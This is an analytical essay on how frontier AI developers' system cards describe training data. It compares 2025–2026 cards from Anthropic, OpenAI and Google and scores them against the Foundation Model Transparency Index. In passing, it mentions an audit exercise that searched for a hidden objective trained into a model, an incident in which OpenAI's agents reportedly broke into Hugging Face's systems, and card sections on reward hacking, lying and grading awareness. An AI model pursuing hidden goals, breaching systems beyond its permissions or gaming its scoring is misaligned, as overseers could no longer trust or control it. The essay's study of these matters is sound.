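# Training-data disclosure in frontier AI system cards, and what outside auditors can do with it

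## What is a system card, and what could it say about training data?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes when it releases a model. In it, the developer describes how it trained and tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Some developers call it a model card. The cards discussed here are for frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

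Much of a typical card describes the model's behaviour. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, Anthropic reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, how it handles conversations about suicide, and how well it withstands attacks while using software tools. Anthropic also names three broad sources of training data (public internet content, public and private datasets, and text from other models) and two methods of cleaning it. Readers need to know what developers do with data to judge how much such a passage leaves out.

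### How a developer assembles the data

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Frontier developers publish little about how they build this corpus, so the best guide is an open project. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents nearly every step with numbers. The largest Olmo 3 model is small by frontier standards, and a commercial pipeline will mix its data in different proportions and probably use different sources.

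Most of the text comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. The Olmo team began with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, which together held 252.6 billion documents. The team also ran its own crawler over academic sites and collected 238 million PDF files. That crawler identified itself, did not bypass paywalls, and obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic runs a crawler named ClaudeBot. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 commits the company to following robots.txt "where appropriate" and to respecting paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs.

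Developers can add material that crawlers don't reach. They buy or license archives from publishers and other owners, under contracts that limit how they may use the text. They may keep their users' conversations where terms and settings allow it. They pay contractors to write good answers, to choose the better of two answers, or to write and solve problems in a field they know. They also generate synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model, such as a worked mathematics problem or an answer for the new model to imitate.

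The next step, filtering, removes most of the web pages. The Olmo team dropped spam and adult sites by address, then documents that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and then documents that a classifier did not recognise as English. These filters cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Many filters are simple thresholds. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao et al., 2026) lists common ones, which keep documents with 50 to 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten letters, or no more than 30% duplicate lines. Other filters are trained models that score pages for qualities such as educational value.

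Deduplication follows, because the same text appears repeatedly on the web. For Olmo, two-thirds of the surviving documents were exact copies of others, and removing those left 12.8 billion documents. Removing near-copies, such as the same article with different site headers, left 9.8 billion. A further pass cut passages that recurred across the corpus.

The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each kind of text goes into training. The team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many tiny models on different mixes, and used their scores to predict the best mix for the large model. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawn from a pool of 9.31 trillion. About three-quarters of the mix came from the general web, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.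 The pool contained 137 billion tokens of code and the final mix contained 409 billion, so the code appears in the mix about three times over.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow requests. This was still true of Olmo after a bridging stage of 100 billion tokens that mixed in exercises and instructions. In post-training, developers use different data to teach the model to follow requests more reliably. They train it on example answers, on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts score higher. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, pre-training and the bridging stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

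Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, but that text has a large effect on behaviour. *Olmo 3* gives the outsized effect of task data on test results as one reason for keeping it out of pre-training altogether. Xu and colleagues point out that a pre-training corpus is largely fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts can become training data. A sentence about "the training data" in a system card may describe either a web corpus or a few thousand contractors' answers if it does not name the training stage.

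### From datasheets to system cards

The idea of documenting datasets predates frontier models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, just as every electronic component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics. The paper lists questions for the datasheet to answer. How many items does the dataset contain, and are they a sample of something larger? What errors and redundancies does it have? When did its creators collect it, and did people write the material in the same period? Who did the collecting, and how much were they paid? If the data concerns people, did they know about the collection, did they consent, and can they withdraw their consent? Other questions cover cleaning, whether the raw data still exists, licences, corrections and older versions.

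One aim of a datasheet was to let a reader without the dataset reconstruct it from the answers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, takes time to write, and may expose its publisher to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. When they tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip a section labeled as covering legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

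*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shifted the focus from the dataset to the trained model. It proposed a model card, a record of one or two pages covering what the model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it should not be used. Ideally, the card would cover the training data as fully as the test data, stating which datasets the developer used, why it chose them, and how it processed them. If the training data was proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, the developer could give only basic details of how it was distributed over groups, plus anything that might reveal likely biases. One of the paper's two example cards, for a classifier of toxic comments, used this exception. It describes the training data as proprietary but adds that it consists of comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York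 Times, labelled by crowdworkers.

Both proposals caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Data Cards*, by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), reported on more than 20 similar dataset summaries, which covered upstream sources, collection and annotation.

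*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) reports that Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, starting with one for the ranking of Instagram's feed. Meta reasoned that a product contains many models, so a card for one of them leaves out the rest. OpenAI then used the term for its document describing GPT-4's dangers and the testing done by more than fifty outside experts. According to Samadi, a model card explains how to understand and use a model, while a system card explains how a developer assessed a system, constrained it and decided to release it.

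That change of purpose probably explains much about how system cards describe training data. A system card exists mainly to justify a release, and no agreed template requires the developer to answer the questions in a datasheet. Mitchell and colleagues expected that a datasheet could accompany each model card. A frontier model draws on many datasets, and a developer that publishes only the card leaves out the document that would have held the detail.

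### A scale of detail

A developer could disclose a lot or a little about its training data without disclosing everything. The table lists possible disclosures, from least to most detailed, for an invented company, Larkfield, that trains a model partly on posts from WardTalk, an invented forum where nurses discuss their work.

| Level of detail | What Larkfield would publish |
|---|---|
| Source categories | Public web pages, licensed data and synthetic data |
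| Named datasets | Common Crawl, the WardTalk archive and a list of others |
| Sizes and shares | WardTalk: 2.5 billion tokens, used twice, so 0.05% of 10 trillion pre-training tokens |
| Dates and dataset versions | WardTalk archive, second edition; posts from January 2009 to June 2025, copied in August 2025 |
| Licences and provenance | Bought from the forum's owner for three years; members wrote the posts under terms that have allowed resale since 2019 |
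| Filtering rules | Dropped posts under 50 words, posts that name a patient, and near-copies: 38% of the archive |
| The data itself | The posts, as the model received them |

A nurse who wrote on WardTalk can tell whether the forum is in the data if the system card names its sources, but not if it gives only their categories. Names alone still mislead about quantity, since different datasets often hold the same pages. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, combined three separately named web collections that all derive from Common Crawl, along with two sources of arXiv papers and two that contain Wikipedia. Removing duplicates within and across its sources cut 11.6% of the tokens. WardTalk's public pages might likewise be in both Common Crawl and the licensed archive.

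Dataset sizes measured in tokens are hard to compare because each developer's software splits text differently. *SwaFlow* (2026) retrained models on Olmo's published mix and counted 6.35 trillion tokens, where the Olmo team had counted 5.93 trillion. For the code alone, the counts were 521 billion and 409 billion. Percentage shares are more comparable than totals, though not perfectly so.

Dates matter because a single knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, can hide different end dates for different sources. Olmo's web pages run to December 2024, its mathematical web pages to September 2024, its arXiv papers to April 2023 and its Wikipedia copy to March 2023. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest that audits of disclosure could push developers to publish a cutoff for each source for this reason.

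Filtering rules can change a corpus more than the choice of sources does. Xu and colleagues report that one early rule, which kept only lines ending in punctuation, removes about 30% of tokens. They also cite a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a popular quality classifier's decision on about 7% of them. A word such as "classification" in a system card could refer to a filter that removes child abuse material, one that selects good prose, or both.

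Even a very open developer can omit a detail needed to rebuild its training data. The Olmo team published its data mix with certain repeated passages marked for removal, but *SwaFlow* found no statement of how to remove them and left them in, so the rebuilt corpus differs from the one used to train the original models. The marked passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of the text.

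A developer does not have to follow the levels in order. Larkfield could publish its filtering rules without naming any dataset, or describe its licences without giving sizes. Releasing the data itself is the only disclosure in the table that would let an outsider search for a particular post, but it is also the only one that would republish the nurses' words.

### Three kinds of outside audit

In an outside audit, someone who is not on the developer's staff checks a claim about its model. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the developer hires, from third parties it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. For training data, what the auditor can see matters more than who pays them, and there are three broad cases.

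Anyone can audit a developer's public documents. Academic researchers compare cards across companies and over time, and rightsholders (authors, publishers, photographers) look for signs that a developer used their work. Regulators check whether legally required documents exist and are complete, as EU law and some US state laws now allow. Auditors can find omissions and contradictions this way, but documents alone don't establish that a statement is true. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that a card is only as accurate as its author is honest, and they recommended third-party audits alongside it.

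**Access to the model.** The auditor sends the model questions and studies its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access, and calls it white-box access when the auditor can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Independent evaluators use such access to test for dangerous abilities, and researchers and rightsholders use it to look for traces of particular texts. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit and rate access to training data lower, because the same data can produce many different models depending on how the developer trains them. Their argument is persuasive for audits of how a model behaves. But access to the data is more useful for finding out what a model was trained on, because the data would settle that question, while the model's answers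 are only indirect evidence.

**Confidential records or data.** An auditor with this access sees material that the public does not, such as dataset inventories, contracts, filtering code or the corpus itself. Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access. They list tasks for which querying a model is poorly suited, such as tracing a fault to its source, checking compliance with copyright law, and looking for poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. As evidence that examining data is useful, they cite audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, which found hateful and sexual material and images of child abuse that users of popular public datasets had overlooked. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team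 with the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise cannot show how much the data contributed on its own.

Few auditors get this much access. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that those with more depended on the company's goodwill and sometimes on its money. Regulators with legal powers depend less on that goodwill, as do rightsholders whose lawsuits oblige a company to hand over records. Where access is voluntary, the company can set narrow terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices working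 on seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

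## What did Anthropic's system cards stop saying in 2026?

Each recent Claude system card has a passage near the front headed "Training data and process". It lists the sources of the model's training data, names two cleaning methods, describes Anthropic's web crawler and briefly covers post-training. Most of the text carries over from one card to the next, so readers can find each edit by comparing the cards.

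Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, lists five sources of training data: public web content up to May 2025, non-public material from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from Claude users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated internally. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, repeats this list word for word, including the May 2025 date.

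By 7 April the list of training-data sources had shrunk from 44 words to 17. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, lists public web content, "public and private datasets", and synthetic data from other models. Lack of space can't explain the cut, since the Mythos Preview card runs to more than 240 pages and the Opus 4.6 card to about 210.

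Anthropic also used the three categories from the Mythos Preview card in its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so they weren't specific to that unusual release. Its Transparency Hub, a web page with a short summary of each model, has the same list for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April.

| Model | Date of card | Sources in the list | Date in the passage | Crawler |
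|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Five | Web data up to May 2025 | Unnamed |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Five | Web data up to May 2025 | Unnamed |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Three | None | ClaudeBot |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Three | None | ClaudeBot |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Three | None | ClaudeBot |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Three | None | ClaudeBot |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Three | Knowledge cutoff of May 2026 | ClaudeBot |
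| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Three | Knowledge cutoff of June 2026 | ClaudeBot |

The older list also lacked detail. Anthropic calls the data a "proprietary mix" in all eight cards, and in these passages it never names a dataset, gives a size or a share, or states which stage of training used which source. It describes cleaning the same way throughout, as "deduplication and classification". In 2026 Anthropic dropped distinctions from the list of source categories, which is the least detailed kind of disclosure.

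### Where the five sources went

The older list sorted data by who supplied it: websites, other organisations, paid workers, customers or Anthropic itself. The newer list sorts most data by whether other people can obtain it, and puts machine-written text in its own category. The categories in the two lists therefore can't be matched exactly.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that trains a model on nurses' forum posts, buys the forum's archive, pays some nurses to write good answers, and keeps the conversations of nurses who let it train on them. Under Anthropic's older wording, Larkfield would have reported non-public third-party data, contractors' data and users' data, but the newer wording would let it report all three as "private datasets".

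The public web data category is unchanged apart from the date, but it now overlaps with a new category, "public datasets". Common Crawl, the archive that supplied most of Olmo's web pages, is a public dataset made of public web pages, so a developer that downloads it could count it in either category. "Public datasets" may also cover material that fit none of the older categories, such as a collection of exercises that a university has released for training.

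The system cards most likely now describe non-public data from third parties as "private datasets". Without the words "third parties", readers can't tell whether someone outside Anthropic supplied the data, because a private dataset could also be one that Anthropic built.

The newer list has no separate entry for labelling services, paid contractors, or users who opted in. Contractors' work would fit easily under "private datasets". Users' conversations fit less well, since few people would call their own chats a dataset, but the wording doesn't exclude them. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic included these sources in a broader category, left them out of the list, or stopped using them.

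The new synthetic category is closest to the older category of data "generated internally at Anthropic", but the two only partly overlap. Data written by Anthropic staff would count only as internal, while model-written text bought from an outside supplier would count only as synthetic. The newer wording makes clear that models wrote some of the training data, which the older wording left vague.

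Anthropic does not say whose models it means by "other models." They could be earlier versions of Claude, open-weight models that anyone can download, or another company's commercial models. The answer has some commercial importance because developers try to stop rivals from training on their models' output. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic notes that its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and it describes new classifiers that detect distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to copy its abilities. Nothing in the cards suggests that Anthropic trains on competitors' output, but the wording does not rule it out.

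Read literally, the phrase also excludes text generated by the model Anthropic is training, but a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. The list is probably best read as an inventory of material Anthropic gathered or prepared rather than of everything that shaped the model.

Outside the list of sources, Anthropic also stopped naming two post-training methods. In the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it named both: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer the training, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's judgements do. In the Mythos Preview card, it instead stated its goal, an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave. Readers can no longer learn from this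 passage that human judgements were used in training.

Naming the crawler, ClaudeBot, is an improvement. Anthropic had already told website owners that they could easily identify its crawler, but it did not include the name in that passage. Owners who know the name can search their visitor logs for it and write a robots.txt rule for it. Anthropic's commitments about the crawler did not change, and it still refers to "industry-standard practices" on robots.txt.

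### Two different dates

The May 2025 date in the older cards applied only to the web data. Anthropic gave no end date for users' conversations, contractors' work or licensed material, any of which could have been newer. Even so, dating the web data was a small step towards the separate cutoff for each source that Cen and Alur recommended.

The date that came back in July 2026 describes what the model knows, not when data collection ended. The Opus 5 card gives May 2026 as the model's "knowledge cutoff date", on its own line after the paragraph on post-training. Anthropic's Transparency Hub defines this as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" (Anthropic, 2026). Data collection may well have ended later. People keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so a crawl that stops in July will contain plenty about March and rather little about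 June. A developer could therefore honestly report a spring knowledge cutoff for a corpus that runs into summer.

Readers could still find a date outside the cards. The Hub gives January 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Opus 4.7, and also for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, whose cards have no date in the training-data passage. An end date for the web data is still missing from that passage in all the later cards in the table.

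### What Anthropic discloses outside the passage

In April, Anthropic kept a separate paragraph saying that it engages crowd workers through "data work platforms" for three tasks: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Choosing between answers usually produces training data, but safety evaluation may not. The paragraph does not mention contractors who write answers or solve specialist problems, whom the older phrase "paid contractors" would have covered. It was already there before April and makes up for only part of what was removed from the list. Its wording also became less specific. Anthropic used to say that its standards for workers' wellbeing were in a document called the Inbound Services Agreement, but since Mythos Preview it has referred to "procurement contracts".

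Several cards have a section called "Training data review", in which Anthropic examines records of what the model did during training. These records do not reveal where the corpus came from. The section is part of the alignment assessment, an assessment of whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In the Fable 5.1 card, the section's subheadings cover the model's awareness that it is being graded, its conduct in computer-use tasks, and lying and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

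Anthropic sometimes names a dataset when a test score depends on it. Shortly after releasing Opus 4.5, it corrected the card's account of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles testing abstract reasoning. Anthropic had written that it trained only on the public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. The reported scores, though, came from a semi-private set that it had kept out of training. The correction gives more detail about one small set of puzzles than the training-data passage gives about any source.

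The fullest list of sources is in a privacy document. Anthropic's model training notice explains how the company handles personal data when it trains its models, and as it stood in early December 2026 it listed:

- public web pages, which ClaudeBot collects;
- third-party datasets that Anthropic buys, finds openly available or obtains by agreement, which may include "physical texts" and non-public datasets from businesses;
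- users' inputs and Claude's outputs, where a user sent them as feedback, Anthropic flagged them for breaking its usage policy, or the user opted in to training;
- data that Anthropic generates internally.

Four of the five older categories are recognisable in the notice, and only contractors are missing. The notice also mentions feedback, flagged conversations and physical texts (presumably scanned printed works), none of which appeared in either version of the system-card list, though the older cards did mention users who had opted in. The notice makes a firmer commitment on robots.txt than the cards did, stating that ClaudeBot "respects" the file's instructions.

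The notice can't fully replace the lost wording, though, because it covers all of Anthropic's models together, while a system card is supposed to provide evidence about one. It also describes only what the company *may* collect. Readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 on a given source, or whether it used flagged conversations to train the model itself or only the tools that screen for misuse. Anthropic writes that it may use the same material at several stages and again for newer models.

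### Users' conversations

The missing reference to users is notable because Anthropic had recently widened the ways their conversations could enter training. In August 2025 it announced new consumer terms that required people on its free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, it could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers or to developers who use Claude through its API.

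The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both published after that announcement, mention users who had opted in. Anthropic had dropped the mention by the Mythos Preview card, about seven months after it changed its terms. The timing doesn't explain the omission, but Anthropic stopped mentioning user data in its cards when it had permission to use more of it.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, in a version dated 2 October 2026, lists "user data" among the training data sources for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but the system cards for both models omit it.

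The Hub's entries for three models that followed in September and October all mention user data, but in different words. The Opus 5.5 entry has only "user data", with no reference to permission. The Haiku 5.5 entry specifies data from feedback or bug reports and data that users "have explicitly permitted for training". For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic writes that the mix "may also include" such data. The Sonnet and Haiku entries also have a new phrase, "other sources, such as synthetic data", so readers can no longer assume that Anthropic has named every category.

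The Hub's entries contain copying errors. The one for Sonnet 5 attributes the model's test results to the "Claude 4.8 system card" and lists audio output, though Anthropic describes the model in its own system card as producing only text. If "user data" appeared in just one entry, it might be another error, but it appears in the entries for six models, in three different wordings, which looks deliberate. Anthropic may also have revised the entries for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 after publishing their cards, in which case it corrected the summaries and left the longer documents unchanged.

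Anthropic most likely kept using some user data through 2026 and left it out of the cards. The training notice supports this, since it lists user data for Anthropic's models in general and allows the company to reuse old material in new models. This is still an inference, and a weak one for models such as Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, because both their cards and the Hub omit user data. A person who opted in during the autumn of 2025 can't learn from either source whether Anthropic trained those models on their conversations.

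### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives no reason for the new wording in the introduction to the Mythos Preview card, although it explains other differences from earlier cards there. For instance, it says the section on its release decision has a new structure because it had updated its safety policy. The changelog, which begins the day after publication, has no entry on training data, though it is detailed enough to record two mistyped model names. The lack of an entry is weak evidence, since a changelog records corrections to one card rather than changes from the previous card.

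The EU AI Act may have influenced the newer wording. Anthropic added a sentence to the Mythos Preview card that identifies its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its "general-purpose AI models" in the European Economic Area. "Provider" and "general-purpose AI model" are terms from the Act, which also requires a public summary of training content. Anthropic last updated its summary for Opus 5 on 23 July, the day before the date on the model's system card. The European Commission's template for these summaries has headings for public datasets, private datasets, data from online sources, user data and synthetic data. The newer system-card list uses much the same divisions, and the Hub's entry for Opus 5 matches them almost exactly.

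Anthropic may therefore have rewritten the passage to fit categories it had to use in Europe anyway. That would explain the split into public and private datasets, the new synthetic category, and perhaps why the passage no longer mentions contractors, since the template has no separate heading for them. It would not explain why the passage also stopped mentioning users, because the template does have a heading for them.

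## Do other developers disclose more, and is disclosure falling?

Anthropic's main competitors also describe their training data in a paragraph or less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three types of sources: public information on the internet, information OpenAI gets through partnerships with third parties, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This is about as much detail as Anthropic's older list of five sources, though OpenAI doesn't mention text written by models. OpenAI describes its data cleaning in slightly more detail than Anthropic does. It filters for quality, tries to reduce personal information, and uses classifiers to keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors.

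Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated the sentence about sources, changing only the model's name. The text on filtering was also nearly the same, though OpenAI no longer named its Moderation API, a harmful-content detector that outside developers can also use.

OpenAI then cut the passage from 96 words to 23 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. The company states only that it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, in part to reduce personal information. It names no source category, so Anthropic's three categories are now the fuller disclosure. The omission is odd because, in the same card, OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data", which it does not describe. OpenAI added six entries to the card's change log during September, on matters such as a misconfigured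 health test, but none concerns training data.

OpenAI has been this brief before. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it declined to explain how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety, although it did mention public and licensed data. That October, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gave OpenAI as an example of a developer that had openly chosen not to be transparent. OpenAI disclosed more in its August 2024 card for GPT-4o. It gave October 2023 as the end date of the pre-training data, separated the data into web pages, code and mathematics, and images and audio, and named the picture library Shutterstock as a partner. OpenAI therefore disclosed more in 2024 than in 2023, then less with GPT-5, and by Astra it disclosed less in one respect than it had for GPT-4.

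### Google's cards

Google sorts its data mainly by type of content. For the Gemini 2.5 models, including the one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, it lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data. It separately lists instructions paired with responses, human preferences, and examples of tool use as post-training data. Anthropic and OpenAI do not separate the two stages in their lists, but they disclose more than Google does about where their data came from. Google's "video" category, for example, could include videos from public websites, licensed libraries or customers' uploads.

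Google disclosed more about its training data in November 2025. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said that the card contained more information than earlier ones and that it hoped more detail about the training dataset would help developers. The additions include a list of source types, among them public datasets, crawled pages and licensed data. Anthropic shortened its own list five months later.

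For smaller updates, Google refers readers to earlier cards. Under "Training Dataset", Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states only that the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Cross-references save repetition when there are many cards to maintain, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows seven that it published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. They work well for a model's architecture, which may not change between versions, but less well for its training data. Google describes 3.8 Flash as better than 3.7 Flash at software engineering and office work, and gains of that kind usually come at least partly from new post-training data, which readers won't find in an older model's card.

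### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Reading the disclosures side by side shows which company names more sources, but measuring how much each one leaves out requires a common standard. The best-known standard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (a foundation model is roughly a general-purpose model). Researchers at Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton created the index, according to its home page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The team published the first edition in October 2023 and the third in December 2025.

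The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, which the team applies to each company's flagship model. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explain, 34 of them concern the resources that went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Twenty of the first group are about data:

- twelve on acquisition, such as the largest public datasets, the crawler's name, the licensed sources, and the models that wrote any synthetic data;
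- three on processing, which cover the cleaning methods, their purposes and how the developer implemented them;
- five on properties, namely size, languages, subject areas, whether any outsider has access, and whether an outsider could assemble the same data.

A company earns another point, in the group of indicators about the model, if it reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned it.

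Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts, and a sample answer that would earn the point. The samples don't demand much detail: "3 x 10^12 tokens of text" is precise enough for the size of the data, and a company needs to name only the five largest sources. A company can even earn some points without providing the information, for example by stating that a contract forbids it to reveal what it paid for licensed data, or that it doesn't know how its data workers are treated.

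Two members of the team score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sends each company its scores, and the company can correct errors or supply more information. This step raised the average score by almost ten points.

### Would Anthropic's shorter list earn a point?

The first data indicator covers how a developer acquired its data. The notes list six methods and allow for others. For Claude 4, released in May 2025, the team relied on Anthropic's sentence listing five sources, which was the same as the later one for Opus 4.5 except for the date of the web data. Anthropic received the point for that sentence, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. OpenAI did not receive the point for the sentence in its o3 card about three groups of sources. The table shows both sentences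 beside the newer Claude list, which the team has not scored.

| Method in the index | Claude 4: five sources | OpenAI o3: three groups | Claude Mythos Preview: three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Public datasets" |
| Crawling the web | Public web data, with a crawler | Public internet information | Public web data, with a crawler |
| Data from the developer's own products | Users who opted in | Users | Not mentioned |
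| Licensing from others | Non-public third-party data | Third-party partnerships | Possibly "private datasets" |
| New data from people | Labelling services and contractors | Human trainers and researchers | Not in the list |
| New data from models | "Generated internally" | Not mentioned | Synthetic data from other models |
| Result | Point | No point | Not scored |

The scorers read Anthropic's older sentence generously. They took data "generated internally" to mean synthetic data, though Anthropic's staff could have written it. The sample answer also states which methods the developer did not use, which Anthropic had not done.

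The scorers were stricter with OpenAI, giving it a zero because its methods were "unclearly stated", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The two sentences are not very different, since OpenAI also mentions users, partners and paid people. OpenAI may have missed the point because it grouped users, trainers and researchers in one phrase and didn't mention a crawler in the passage. Google missed the same point because it introduced its list with "for example", and the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete, as Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows.

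Anthropic's three-source sentence would probably score zero by these precedents. It is clearer than the old one about public datasets and synthetic data, but "private datasets" is vaguer than the wording that lost OpenAI the point, and the list leaves out users. A lenient scorer might still accept it, because Anthropic names several methods and doesn't hedge with "for example".

Even so, Anthropic might keep the point, because the index scores everything a company has made public. The team took ClaudeBot's name from a help page because the Claude 4 card didn't include it, and they could likewise use Anthropic's Transparency Hub and training notice to fill the gaps in the newer list. A company's score therefore may not reflect a change in its system cards.

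Anthropic would lose at most one point for the shorter list. Under the five-source wording, it had earned only three of the 20 data points, and two of those were for its crawler and for notifying users that their data may go into training. It had already missed the other 17. For example, mentioning opted-in users did not earn the point for user data because Anthropic had not specified which products the data came from. It missed the point for cleaning methods because it introduced "deduplication and classification" with the word "including", so the list may not have been complete. For most of the others, such as size, languages, subject areas and licensed sources, it answered that the information was proprietary.

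### How the other companies scored

Readers can also use the index to assess developers whose cards give little detail or are hard to compare. This table gives the 2025 results for eight of the 13 companies.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
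| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for last place. Training data was among the weakest areas for almost every company. The 13 companies averaged 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest result in the index. Eight companies earned no points for data properties.

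Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights, yet they disclose little more about data than companies that keep their weights private. All three earned the point for disclosing the size of their data, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) described Llama 4's model card as about as brief as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which members of the UK parliament had criticised. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lists "No information provided" for Grok 3's data acquisition methods.

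Some companies disclose more when asked, so their system cards understate what they are willing to make public. Google told the index team that it generates synthetic data with its own Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2 models, which earned it a point. Anthropic's phrase "other models" doesn't identify which models generate its synthetic data.

IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, and it was the only company to name its licensed data sources. Its score shows that a company can answer all of these questions and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about what a frontier developer could reveal without hurting its business. IBM put the total cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, so a competitor who copied its recipe would gain far less than one who copied Anthropic's. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses. The three highest scorers all sell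 to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want assurances about data because they take on some of the model's risks.

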